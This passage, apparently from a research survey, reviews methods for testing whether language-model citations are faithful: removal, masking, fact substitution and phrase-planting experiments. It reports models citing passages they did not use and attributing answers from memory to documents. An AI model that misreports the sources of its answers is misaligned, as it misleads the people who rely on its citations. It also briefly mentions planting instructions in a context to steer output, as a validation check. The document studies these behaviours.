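### Fitting a model to many random removals

Testing every combination of pages would avoid the need to find copies in advance, but a 40-page report has 780 pairs of pages and 9,880 sets of three. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, test a random sample of combinations instead:

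1. Software divides the document into sources, usually sentences.
2. It makes a number of versions of the document, often 32, and decides at random whether to keep or delete each source in each version, with equal chances.
3. The language model calculates how probable the original statement is with each version. The software converts this probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), called the logit, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
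4. The software fits a formula that predicts the logit from the sources present.

For a document with d sources, the formula is:

*predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d*

Here v is 1 if the version contains the source and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. The weight w is the source's score, the amount by which including the source is supposed to raise the logit.

In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences using 32 versions. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a kind of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this works because a model often relies on only a few sources for any one passage of its output. The number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

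Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on questions about Wikipedia articles and on summaries of news stories. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite scored highest generally lowered the probability that the model would generate the statement at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods. The researchers also planted instructions in the context that made the model produce a particular output, so they could check the scores against a known cause. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

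### What random removals cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 removals take 32 times as much computation as generating the original response, though a computer can process the shortened versions in parallel and reuse them for every statement in the answer. Each version keeps about half of the text, so the model processes the equivalent of 16 full documents. For the average file in MMLongBench-Doc, that is about 760 pages per question.

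Leave-one-out requires fewer runs for pages than for sentences. A 40-page report needs only 40 runs, although each run covers 39 pages. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce the computation, such as using a smaller model as a stand-in or testing large parts of the document before the smaller parts within them. Smaller stand-ins gave scores that matched the original model's less closely. Starting with large parts could also make the duplication problem worse. Deleting the chapter that contains page 17 would change little while page 31 remained, so the pages in that chapter might never be tested individually.

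The computation required also limited what *ProvenAI* could measure. It used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and gave a small Qwen2.5 model ten retrieved passages for each. The model answered 53.53% correctly, and its citations scored 71.55% for agreement with the expected titles. A removal test would have needed eleven runs per question, so the full evaluation left it out. The results list an influence score of 0.0000 only because the evaluation did not measure influence.

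*ProvenAI* reports influence for one question, whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two expected passages. Removing one cited passage had a strong effect by *ProvenAI*'s measure, and removing the other had a weak effect. Seven of the eight uncited passages also counted as influential. The paper calls this a "citation-influence gap".

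This example is weak evidence that the model used the seven uncited passages. The influence score depends mainly on how many words of the response change, so a response that still said "yes" in different words could score highly. The average score was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so removing almost any passage changed almost all of the wording. The cut-off for "influential" is normally the median score for that question, so at least half of the passages pass it however little they matter. A control that removed irrelevant text of the same length would help show how much of the rewording came from changing the prompt at all.

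### Whether ContextCite solves the duplication problem

Random removals do catch some duplicated facts that leave-one-out misses, because some versions lack every copy. About a quarter of the random versions of the company report would contain neither page 17 nor page 31. In the half of versions that contain page 31, removing page 17 lowers the log-probability by 0.1. In the other half, it lowers it by 3.7. A linear fit to the log-probabilities would average the two and give page 17 a score of 1.9, and page 31 would get the same. (ContextCite's logits would give different numbers but the same pattern.)

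Both pages therefore get a substantial score, which is an improvement on 0.1. But the formula wrongly predicts that deleting page 17 alone would lower the log-probability by 1.9. It also divides the credit equally, even if the model read only one of the pages.

The method gets worse as the number of copies grows. If a fact appears in five places, on average only one random version in 32 will lack all five. A run of 32 versions has about a 36% chance of including no such version, and then every copy may look unimportant. Even with unlimited versions, each of the five copies would get only a sixteenth of the credit that a single source would get.

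Cohen-Wang and colleagues foresaw that a linear formula might fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest keeping a few of the random versions out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts their results. Yuan and colleagues later measured the effect with Qwen3-4B, using 128 removals. The marked block's average rank among all the blocks was 2.7 for facts without copies and 13.0 for facts with copies. When there were copies, the marked block received about a third of the score. All the copies together received about as much as a single source would have, so ContextCite had split the score between them.

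A model's earlier sentences can also duplicate information from the pages. Suppose the answer to the question about the company report reads, "Capital spending rose from $40 million to $48 million. That is an increase of 20%." When ContextCite tests the second sentence, the first stays in the context, and the model can calculate the 20% from it without any page of the report. The pages may then score close to zero for a statement that came from them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which a person's age follows from a birth year in the previous sentence. An evaluator would have to trace each statement back through the earlier ones.

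### Masking the evidence in DocTrace

A removal test can mask only what the model cited and check whether the answer changes, instead of searching the whole document for influential text. Xiang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on MMLongBench-Doc in *DocTrace*, using a system that lists its evidence before it answers.

DocTrace first shows small, low-resolution images of all the pages to a vision-language model, which picks out the pages likely to contain evidence. A parser divides those pages into blocks, such as paragraphs, tables and charts. The model then receives the chosen pages at higher resolution, with the blocks outlined and numbered, and writes an "evidence graph" followed by the answer. For the company report, one entry in the graph might cite the block on page 4 that gives $40 million, and another might cite the block on page 17 that gives $48 million. A third entry would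 refer to those two and conclude that spending rose 20%.

The model is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that Xiang and colleagues trained on graphs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and checked by GPT-5.5. They then trained it further with rewards for correct answers and for "graph faithfulness". The faithfulness reward depends largely on how well the model's graph matches a reference graph, so it encourages the model to cite the evidence another model would cite, but it does not measure whether the model relied on that evidence.

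DocTrace answered 52.9% of the MMLongBench-Doc questions correctly, compared with 38.5% for the original Qwen3-VL-8B reading the whole document. Its main weakness was page selection. It found the marked page for 78.3% of single-page questions, but found all the marked pages for only 46.5% of questions that needed several. When it had all the marked pages, it answered about 60% of both kinds of question correctly.

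Xiang and colleagues report that 99.5% of the evidence in the graphs was "grounded", meaning only that the cited block numbers existed. Their masking test is more informative. They took questions DocTrace had answered correctly, masked the blocks cited in the graph and ran the model again. As a control, they masked the same number of uncited blocks.

| Blocks masked | Answers that changed | Answers tested | Share |
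|---|---|---|---|
| Cited in the graph | 264 | 319 | 82.8% |
| Not cited | 30 | 313 | 9.6% |

The difference is too large to come from chance. Some of it could come from the control, which matched the number of blocks but not necessarily the amount of text. A cited block may be a whole table and an uncited one a page heading. Yuan and colleagues matched their random masks by area instead and found that the masks changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of correct answers, so a stricter control would probably not have eliminated the difference.

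The remaining 55 answers did not change when the cited blocks were removed. In some cases the model may have known or guessed the answer, and in others the selected pages may have repeated the cited information elsewhere. Such copies are less of a problem with DocTrace's page selection than with a whole document. If the selector had given the model only pages 4 and 17 of the company report, the model could not have used the $48 million figure on page 31 instead.

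### Whether the test shows that the model followed its graph

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the graphs capture evidence that "genuinely supports the model's predictions". The masking test supports this conclusion if they mean that the answers generally depend on the cited blocks, but it does not show that the model used the graphs to reach its answers.

Suppose an annotator who had never seen DocTrace's output listed the blocks on pages 4 and 17 as the evidence for the 20%. Masking those blocks would change the model's answer just as often, even though the model never saw the annotator's list. Any accurate list of the evidence would pass the test, including one a search program made after the model answered.

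The model may not use the graph in its answer, even though it writes the graph first. Xiang and colleagues describe the answer mathematically as depending only on the graph and the question. But in the training prompt they show, the page images and the text of the blocks are still in the model's context when it writes the answer, so it could take the two figures straight from the pages.

A more direct test would change the graph and keep the pages the same. If someone changed last year's spending in the graph from $40 million to $44 million and the model then answered 9%, the answer would have depended on the graph. If the model still answered 20%, it would have used the page or worked out the answer before writing the graph.

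Some indirect evidence suggests that the graph affects the answers. When Xiang and colleagues removed the graph step from an earlier version of DocTrace, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.2%, and on questions that needed several pages it fell from 37.7% to 30.2%. Writing the graph may help the model combine facts, or writing out the evidence may just make it attend to the right blocks. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that masking does not establish that the model internally follows the graph.

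This objection matters less to someone who only wants to know about the page citations. Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation does not depend on how the citation was chosen, so by that standard most of the citations that Xiang and colleagues tested may well have been faithful. But Xiang and colleagues tested only correct answers, and a reader most needs to know whether citations are faithful when the answer is wrong. If a separate process chooses the citations and usually picks good evidence, it may still do so when the model has used something else.

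### Using removal to train better citations

SelfCite turns the removal test into a training signal. Chuang and colleagues add necessity and sufficiency together, and the log-probability with the whole document cancels out:

*reward = log-probability with only the cited text − log-probability without the cited text*

In the company report, suppose pages 17 and 31 together make the $48 million statement as likely as the whole report does. Page 22 is irrelevant, so page 22 alone leaves the statement at −4.0. Three possible citations would then score as follows:

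| Pages cited | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 17 and 31 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 22 | 0 | −3.8 | −3.8 |

The reward is clearly lowest for citing page 22, mostly because of the sufficiency term. It is also much higher for citing both copies than for citing page 17 alone, although page 17 would be enough for a reader. If the model had memorised the figure, all three citations would score close to zero, so their rewards would barely differ.

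Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues had trained to cite sentences. For each statement in its answer, the model generated ten possible citations, of which about five were different on average. The researchers kept the one with the highest reward and left the answer unchanged. They also used answers to 2,000 questions to train the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones, so that it would not have to generate ten for each statement.

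They tested the results on LongBench-Cite.

| Method | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Training on the chosen citations | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| ContextCite with 32 removals | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| ContextCite with 256 removals | 68.9 | 100.8 |

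The comparison with ContextCite is not quite fair, because ContextCite was used to find sources for answers from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SelfCite's task was also easier, since it only had to select from citations that a trained model had already generated.

Longer citations explain at most part of the gain. On the HotpotQA questions, always choosing the longest citation raised F1 from 64.1 to 65.1, while choosing by the full reward raised it to 68.8. Choosing by necessity alone gave 66.6, and choosing by sufficiency alone gave 67.0. In training, though, the model quickly learned to cite more text rather than choose it better. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by padding the rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished them from the preferred ones. F1 after training was 71.5 with the padding and 60.5 without it.

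Chuang and colleagues describe SelfCite as teaching a model to cite the sources it actually uses. LongBench-Cite results cannot confirm this, because the benchmark measures only whether the cited text supports the statement. The improvement does show that a signal based on removing text can help a model choose supporting sentences. Sufficiency probably helps because it resembles a test of support. A model can usually produce a statement from a passage that supports it, even if it did not use that passage the first time.

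ContextCite chose its sentences only by their effect on the model, yet with 256 removals they scored 68.9 for support, slightly above the 65.6 that Zhang and colleagues had measured for GPT-4o's own citations. On these tasks, the sentences that influence a statement must therefore often support it too. Cases where influence and support differ are harder to find with removal tests. Abbas and colleagues compared ten attribution methods and found that leave-one-out, necessity and sufficiency only weakly distinguished between answers from memory and answers from the context.

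### Documents with holes

All of these tests rely on the model processing the altered document much as it processed the original. But a report with missing sentences or grey boxes is unlike what a model normally reads, so an answer may change because the document has become strange or confusing.

Deleting a sentence can also change what the remaining ones mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. In the company report, deleting the line that gives the units as millions of dollars would change the meaning of every number in the table, and the model might then report spending of $48. ContextCite deletes about half of the sentences at once, so it must often change meanings in this way. Measuring sufficiency removes even more, leaving only one page of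 the report.

Random masks changed about a tenth of the answers or fewer in both Xiang and colleagues' and Yuan and colleagues' experiments, so grey boxes alone do not explain why masking the evidence changed most answers. However, these experiments masked only a few blocks or lines, so we can infer little from their controls about methods that remove half of a document or more.

Random masks also do not reproduce the effect of masking the exact place where the answer should be. Yuan and colleagues instructed their models that grey boxes might cover some regions and that they should reply "Not answerable" if the document did not contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues had trained DocTrace on 2,718 examples in which the right response was to refuse because a detail was missing. Suppose such a model had originally recalled the 20% from a news article and then cited pages 4 and 17. With the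 two figures masked, it might refuse to answer because they were missing. The test would count that refusal as evidence that the model had relied on those pages.

Masking part of a page can also make the model seem less dependent on that page than it was. If someone masks the $48 million total but leaves the amounts for buildings, machines and vehicles above it, the model can add them up and reach the same answer, which it did not need to do when the total was visible.

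The tester could avoid some of these problems by replacing the $48 million on both pages with a false figure instead of deleting text. The report would still look complete, so missing text would not lead the model to refuse.

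## Changing facts in the document to detect answers from memory

A substitution test replaces a fact in the document with a false one and repeats the question. If someone changed the $48 million in the company report to $52 million on pages 17 and 31, a model that used the report would answer 30% instead of 20%.

Facts with dates suit this test well. A language model may have learned from its training data that Apple released the first iPhone in 2007. If the passages in its context give the year as 1967, the year in its answer indicates whether it used the passages or its training data. Abbas and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and it answered "June 29, 1967". When they changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952, the model still answered 1977 and cited three passages, none of which still contained that year.

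### From replaced names to replaced dates

The test comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers, and replaced the answer wherever it occurred in the accompanying passage. In one example, a passage about the First World War has the United States declaring war on Taiwan, and the model still answers "Germany". They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated:

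*memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)*

A T5 model, an early language model trained to answer questions from passages, had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its training set and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in that set. Larger models had higher ratios. The ratio excludes answers that match neither version, which were common. For example, when a passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", a model answered "the oiled bird".

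Abbas and colleagues adapted the test to answers with citations:

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips numbers that also appear in the question, because the model could copy those from there.
3. The software replaces the number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles. By default, it moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
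4. The model answers again. If it gives the false number, the claim counts as coming from the passages. If it gives the original number, the claim counts as coming from memory.

The researchers discarded 19% to 24% of cases because the new answer contained neither number, so the rates could be wrong if those cases differ from the rest.

### How often the answer came from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested six open models on 800 questions from ASQA. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory.

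| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 94% |

The four larger models gave citations for claims from memory about as often as for claims from the passages (93% to 98%), so a reader could not tell where a claim came from by whether it had a citation. The two smallest models often left out citations for both kinds of claim.

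The rate rose with size within the Qwen family, though the middle models hardly differed. Llama-3.1-8B had about twice the rate of the Qwen model nearest to it in size. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a similar pattern in 31 models. Larger models generally kept to memory more, but families differed greatly. They also asked the models for the same facts without any conflicting statement. Some small models that had almost never given a book's true author when shown a false one didn't know the true author. The smallest Qwen model's rate of 1.2% may likewise be low because it knows little, rather than because it reads carefully.

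The rate also depends on how false the planted year is:

| Distance of the planted year from the true one | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject a film date of 1830, but older systems did not always do so. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models returned the original answer more often when the substitute was more plausible.

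How much a model answers from memory also depends on the prompt. When Abbas and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B no worked examples of cited answers, 5.4% of its claims came from memory, compared with 12.6% when they gave it four. Fouilhé and colleagues found that in one model, changing only the wording of the question moved the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. A single percentage therefore can't describe how much a model relies on memory in general.

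### Unedited titles and a model that objected

The first version of the test by Abbas and colleagues overcounted answers from memory because the software had changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. The researchers noticed this when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. After they corrected the titles and excluded numbers that appeared in the question, the measured rate of answers from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

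This mistake would be easy to repeat in a long document. Someone who changed the $48 million on page 17 of the company report might miss the same figure on page 31, a bar chart, or a list of amounts that still adds up to $48 million. The copies that Yuan and colleagues found in financial reports would all have to change together.

In 140 cases, 25.7% of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the planted number, but also gave the number from memory and added that the source looked wrong, a type of answer the test had not allowed for. For example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year but added that the dates seemed "unusually high". Llama-3.1-8B gave this type of answer five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never.

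Abbas and colleagues count these cases as answers from the passages because the model reported the planted number. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. When three annotators judged 120 of this model's answers, their majority verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the passage while objecting to it, which the annotators attributed to memory. Neither label fits these answers well, since the model had evidently used both sources.

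### Why checking support misses these answers

Abbas and colleagues next looked for a way to detect claims from memory without editing the passages and rerunning the model. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen claim from memory a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

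Entailment models, which many benchmarks use to check whether a text supports an answer, did no better than guessing. The main one had an average AUROC of 0.51 across the six language models, and three others did little better. Checking only the cited passage did not help much, with an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers explain this by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That can't be the reason, because their edit had removed the remembered number from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number in none of the 35 cases from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment models did not detect a plain contradiction, perhaps because the rest of the sentence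 still matched.

The explanation does hold for an unedited document, where the cited pages can support an answer the model remembered. For example, pages 4 and 17 support the 20% from the news article. The pages would still support such an answer even with better entailment models.

### Comparing ten methods

The methods that worked best compare the model's predictions with and without the passages, at the exact point where the disputed number appears. One uses entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

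*change in entropy = entropy without the passages − entropy with the passages*

If a model learned in training that *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977, its uncertainty about the year will be fairly low without any passages, and adding them will change it little. A small change therefore suggests that the answer came from memory, because the passages would reduce the uncertainty a great deal if the model had not learned the date. Another method uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

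| What the method measures | Methods | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions at the disputed number, with and without passages | Change in entropy; Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.79; 0.79 |
| The same comparison over a whole sentence | ConSens; sentence likelihood | 0.70; 0.67 |
| The effect of removing or isolating passages | Sufficiency; two versions of leave-one-out; necessity | 0.67; 0.62 and 0.61; 0.59 |
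| Support, or preference between sources | Entailment; TrustMargin | 0.51; 0.46 |

Averaging over a sentence weakens the signal because only one or two of its tokens carry the disputed number. Removing a passage is even less informative because the model may be able to produce the number from another passage or from memory. ContextCite, which the researchers ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. None of these methods was designed to separate memory from context, so a low score here doesn't mean they work poorly for their usual purpose.

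An AUROC of 0.79 also overstates how well the best methods would work in a product, because the researchers marked the disputed number in each answer. When the entropy method had to check every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Even with the right number marked, fewer than half of the claims it flagged came from memory, at every threshold and for every model. A developer might accept that if missing a claim from memory were much worse than raising a false alarm.

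The more basic problem is that a model can know a fact and still take it from the page. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of its claims. When the passages were altered to give a false number, it answered from memory for 29 of these claims and used the false number for the other 191. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector "measures what the model *knew* rather than what it *used*". Among the 220 claims, the detector's AUROC was only 0.65.

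### From the edited document back to the original

The substitution test has a similar problem, although Abbas and colleagues use its results as the correct labels. It shows what a model does when the document contradicts its memory, but a reader wants to know what the model did with the original document, which usually agrees with its memory.

Suppose a model has memorized the 20% rise and also calculates it from pages 4 and 17. With the original report, the two figures agree and it answers 20%. When someone changes the $48 million to $52 million, the model calculates 30%, detects the conflict and answers with the memorized 20%. The test counts this as an answer from memory, even though the model read the pages both times.

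The test can also make the opposite error and count an answer as coming from the document when, with the original text, the model would have relied on memory. A model might give the 20% mostly from memory when it reads the original report, and use the pages only when they contain an unexpected figure. The 191 known facts for which Qwen2.5-7B followed the false passages could include cases like this. So the model may have used memory with the original text more or less often than the measured rate suggests.

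Abbas and colleagues acknowledge much of this in an appendix, where they say the quantity is better described as "resistance to contradicting evidence" and that the smallest changes to the year come closest to measuring where an answer came from. Their best estimates for the two models they tested this way are therefore 4.6% and 8.5%.

A model can resist a false document without ignoring documents altogether. In *ClashEval* (2024), Claude Opus, an older model, kept its own correct answer against a false document 58.5% of the time, but when the document was right and its own answer was wrong, it followed the document 90.1% of the time.

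Resistance also varies with the task. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to turn short lists of facts into sentences. A judge scored how accurately the sentences reproduced the lists on a scale from 1 to 5, and false facts lowered the average by only 0.05 points. In one of the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the true year, 1620.

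Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that tests like these "conflate provenance with conflict resolution". To avoid this conflict, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, on a model's internal values from cases where the model knew a fact that the passage left out and cases where the passage stated a fact that the model didn't know. When they applied the probe to questions that the model could answer from either source, it classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage.

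This suggests that models mostly read the answer when it is there, even if they know it. The remaining 12.9% is close to the 13.2% of known facts (29 of 220) for which Qwen2.5-7B did not follow the edit, but the questions and methods differ, so this may be a coincidence. The probe can also be wrong. Its score fell to 0.72 when Brink and colleagues put the answer into an unrelated passage, so that the model had to rely on memory. The probe may partly detect whether the answer's words are present rather than whether the model used them.

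### Letting a model mark its own knowledge

A developer can let a model cite its own knowledge instead of trying to detect answers from memory. A model that may cite only documents has no accurate citation for an answer from memory.

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, propose a format called RAEL for citing both documents and the model's own knowledge. The model reviews the documents and writes down what it knows about the question. It then lists its references, which are either word-for-word extracts from the documents or its own statements with a confidence score, and writes an answer that cites them. One example asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. The model cites a document for the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, and its own statement,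 with a confidence of 0.8, that the capital is Amsterdam.

INTRALIGN is their method for training a model to use the format. To set the confidence scores, the model writes several passages about a question from memory, and the score is the share that contain the right answer. GPT-4o then writes example responses, and software filters out those with wrong answers or unsupported citations. Shen and colleagues trained models on about 1,000 examples and tested them on 500 questions, with these results for Llama-3.1-70B:

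| Where the answer was available | Correct, citing documents only (FRONT) | Correct, RAEL by prompting | Correct, INTRALIGN | Statements supported by their references, INTRALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and memory | 76.7% | 73.1% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Documents only | 65.2% | 63.4% | 71.3% | 60.3% |
| Memory only | 56.1% | 57.3% | 75.6% | 75.7% |

The gain was largest when the documents lacked the answer, which is where permission to use memory should help most. The confidence scores were also fairly accurate, differing from the actual share of true statements by about ten percentage points on average.

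These results don't establish that the labels are true, because Shen and colleagues measure whether a reference supports the answer. A statement that the model presents as its own knowledge can fully support the answer even if the model copied it from a document. The researchers did find some copying of this kind. On questions where only the documents held the answer, the answer appeared in 10.5% of the references that the trained 70B model presented as its own knowledge, and in 5.4% for the trained 8B model.

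They did not test for the opposite mistake, in which a model remembers an answer and then finds an extract to match it. This mistake matters most for page citations. A substitution test could look for it by changing the extract's source and checking whether the answer changes.

Human labels also can't show whether a model remembered a fact that the document states. In *CiteEval* (2025), annotators attribute a fact to the model's own knowledge, using the citation number 0, only if they can't find it in or infer it from the question, the passages or the rest of the response. They would therefore never give a 0 to a remembered fact that a passage also states.

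It is also unclear what models base their reports of their own sources on. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four open models after each answer whether it came from the document or from their own knowledge. The models answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France whether or not the document mentioned it, but named the document as their source only when it mentioned Paris. Experiments on the models' stored internal values showed that these reports depended on information left over from answering the question. But Afendulev and colleagues could not tell whether that information recorded that the model had used the document or only that the document contained the answer.

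### Documents the model cannot know

If a small private firm's report gives capital spending of $48 million and the model answers "$48 million", the figure almost certainly came from the report, because the model is unlikely to have memorised or guessed it. Rates measured on Wikipedia questions therefore overstate how often models answer questions about such facts from memory. When Qwen2.5-7B could not produce a number without the passages, 2.9% of its claims counted as coming from memory, compared with 13.2% when it could.

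In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) came close to testing private documents. They took 100 Wikipedia extracts on famous topics and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure the same. Nine models answered questions about both versions. When a model got a reasoning question wrong in the invented version, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, depending on the model.

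The models were still less accurate on the invented documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Familiarity seems to help a model reason about a text even when it doesn't copy a remembered answer, so models may score slightly lower on private documents than on public ones.

A private document can also contain facts that aren't private, such as a tax rate, a competitor's revenue or a standard contract term. Suppose a confidential contract has a notice period of 30 days. A model might answer "30 days" because that period is common in contracts, and then cite the right clause. A developer could ask the question without the contract to see whether the model gives the same answer, or change the period to 45 days and ask again. The answer after the change would be easier to interpret than one about a famous film, because 45 days is plausible and the model would have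 no memory of this contract that conflicts with it.

If the private firm's report gives the $48 million figure on both page 17 and page 31, ruling out memory does not show which page the model used. Someone could change page 17 alone to $52 million and see which figure the model gives. But the two pages would then disagree, and a model that notices this may choose between them, which it did not have to do with the original.

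## Planting words to see what a citation follows

A planting test shows what changes a model's citation, whereas removal and substitution tests show what changes its answer. The tester copies a few words from the answer onto a page that the model did not cite, leaves everything else unchanged and asks the question again. Suppose a model answers that capital spending was $48 million and cites page 17 of the company report. The tester then adds the words "capital spending was" to the end of page 22, which is about staff training and doesn't give the figure. If the model gives the same answer but now cites page 22, its citation probably depends at least partly on matching words.

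Wallat and colleagues published a test of this kind in December 2024. They reasoned that irrelevant text should not change a faithful citation.

### The experiment on Command R+

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real users' questions, along with five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens each per question. Command R+ first predicts which passages are relevant, then predicts which ones it will cite. Next it writes an answer without citations, and only then writes the answer again with them.

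Command R+ attaches each citation to a short phrase, typically about four tokens long, such as a name. The researchers took a cited phrase from an answer, added it to the end of another passage and ran the model again. They then counted how often the model cited that passage for the same phrase.

| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Cases | Phrase recurred in the new answer | Model cited the planted passage for it | Share of recurring cases |
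|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is 273 of 476 cases in which they had planted a phrase in a relevant but uncited passage and the phrase recurred in the new answer. The model had not cited any of those passages for the phrase before the researchers planted it there, so the figure is not a share of the citations in Command R+'s ordinary answers and does not show that more than half of a product's page numbers are unfaithful.

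The researchers left out cases where the phrase did not recur, because they could not compare citations for two different statements. Out of all 702 cases, the share would be 39%.

In one example, the researchers asked Command R+ who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and gave the model that text as passage 5. This time the model cited passages 1, 2 and 5. The citation to passage 5 is wrong, but the model kept its two original citations, and the test gives no reason to think it had stopped using those passages. The published counts do not separate cases like this from cases where a citation to the planted passage replaced the original ones.

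Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted passages had started to support the answers. Whenever the model had cited a planted passage, they gave it only that passage and asked the question again. The model produced the original phrase 14% to 21% of the time, depending on where they had planted it. When they gave the model only the full set of originally cited passages, it produced the phrase 30% to 41% of the time.

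The researchers conclude that most planted passages did not contain the claim, which seems right for passages like Nixon's speech. But even the original passages led the model to produce the phrase in fewer than half of the cases, so this check would often miss a passage that did contain the claim. The researchers also did not run the model with no passage, or with the same passage before planting. Either run would have helped show whether the 14% to 21% came from the planted words or from memory.

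### Khan and Bhuyan's reproduction

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026) with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence, so the model could cite a planted passage only by replacing the original citation, not by adding to it.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from the Wikipedia article about the actor. Passage 4 was a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman television series, and did not mention Ledger or the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. The model then gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the context.

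Their software always planted the four consecutive words of the sentence that had the most letters. It put them in one of three places:

- a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited
- a passage that the answer had cited, but for a different sentence
- a passage taken from another question, which replaced one of the uncited passages

The software then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked which passage it cited. To measure how much of the result came from the planted words, Khan and Bhuyan compared it with a control in which the context was the same but without those words:

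*attributable rate = share of cases citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them*

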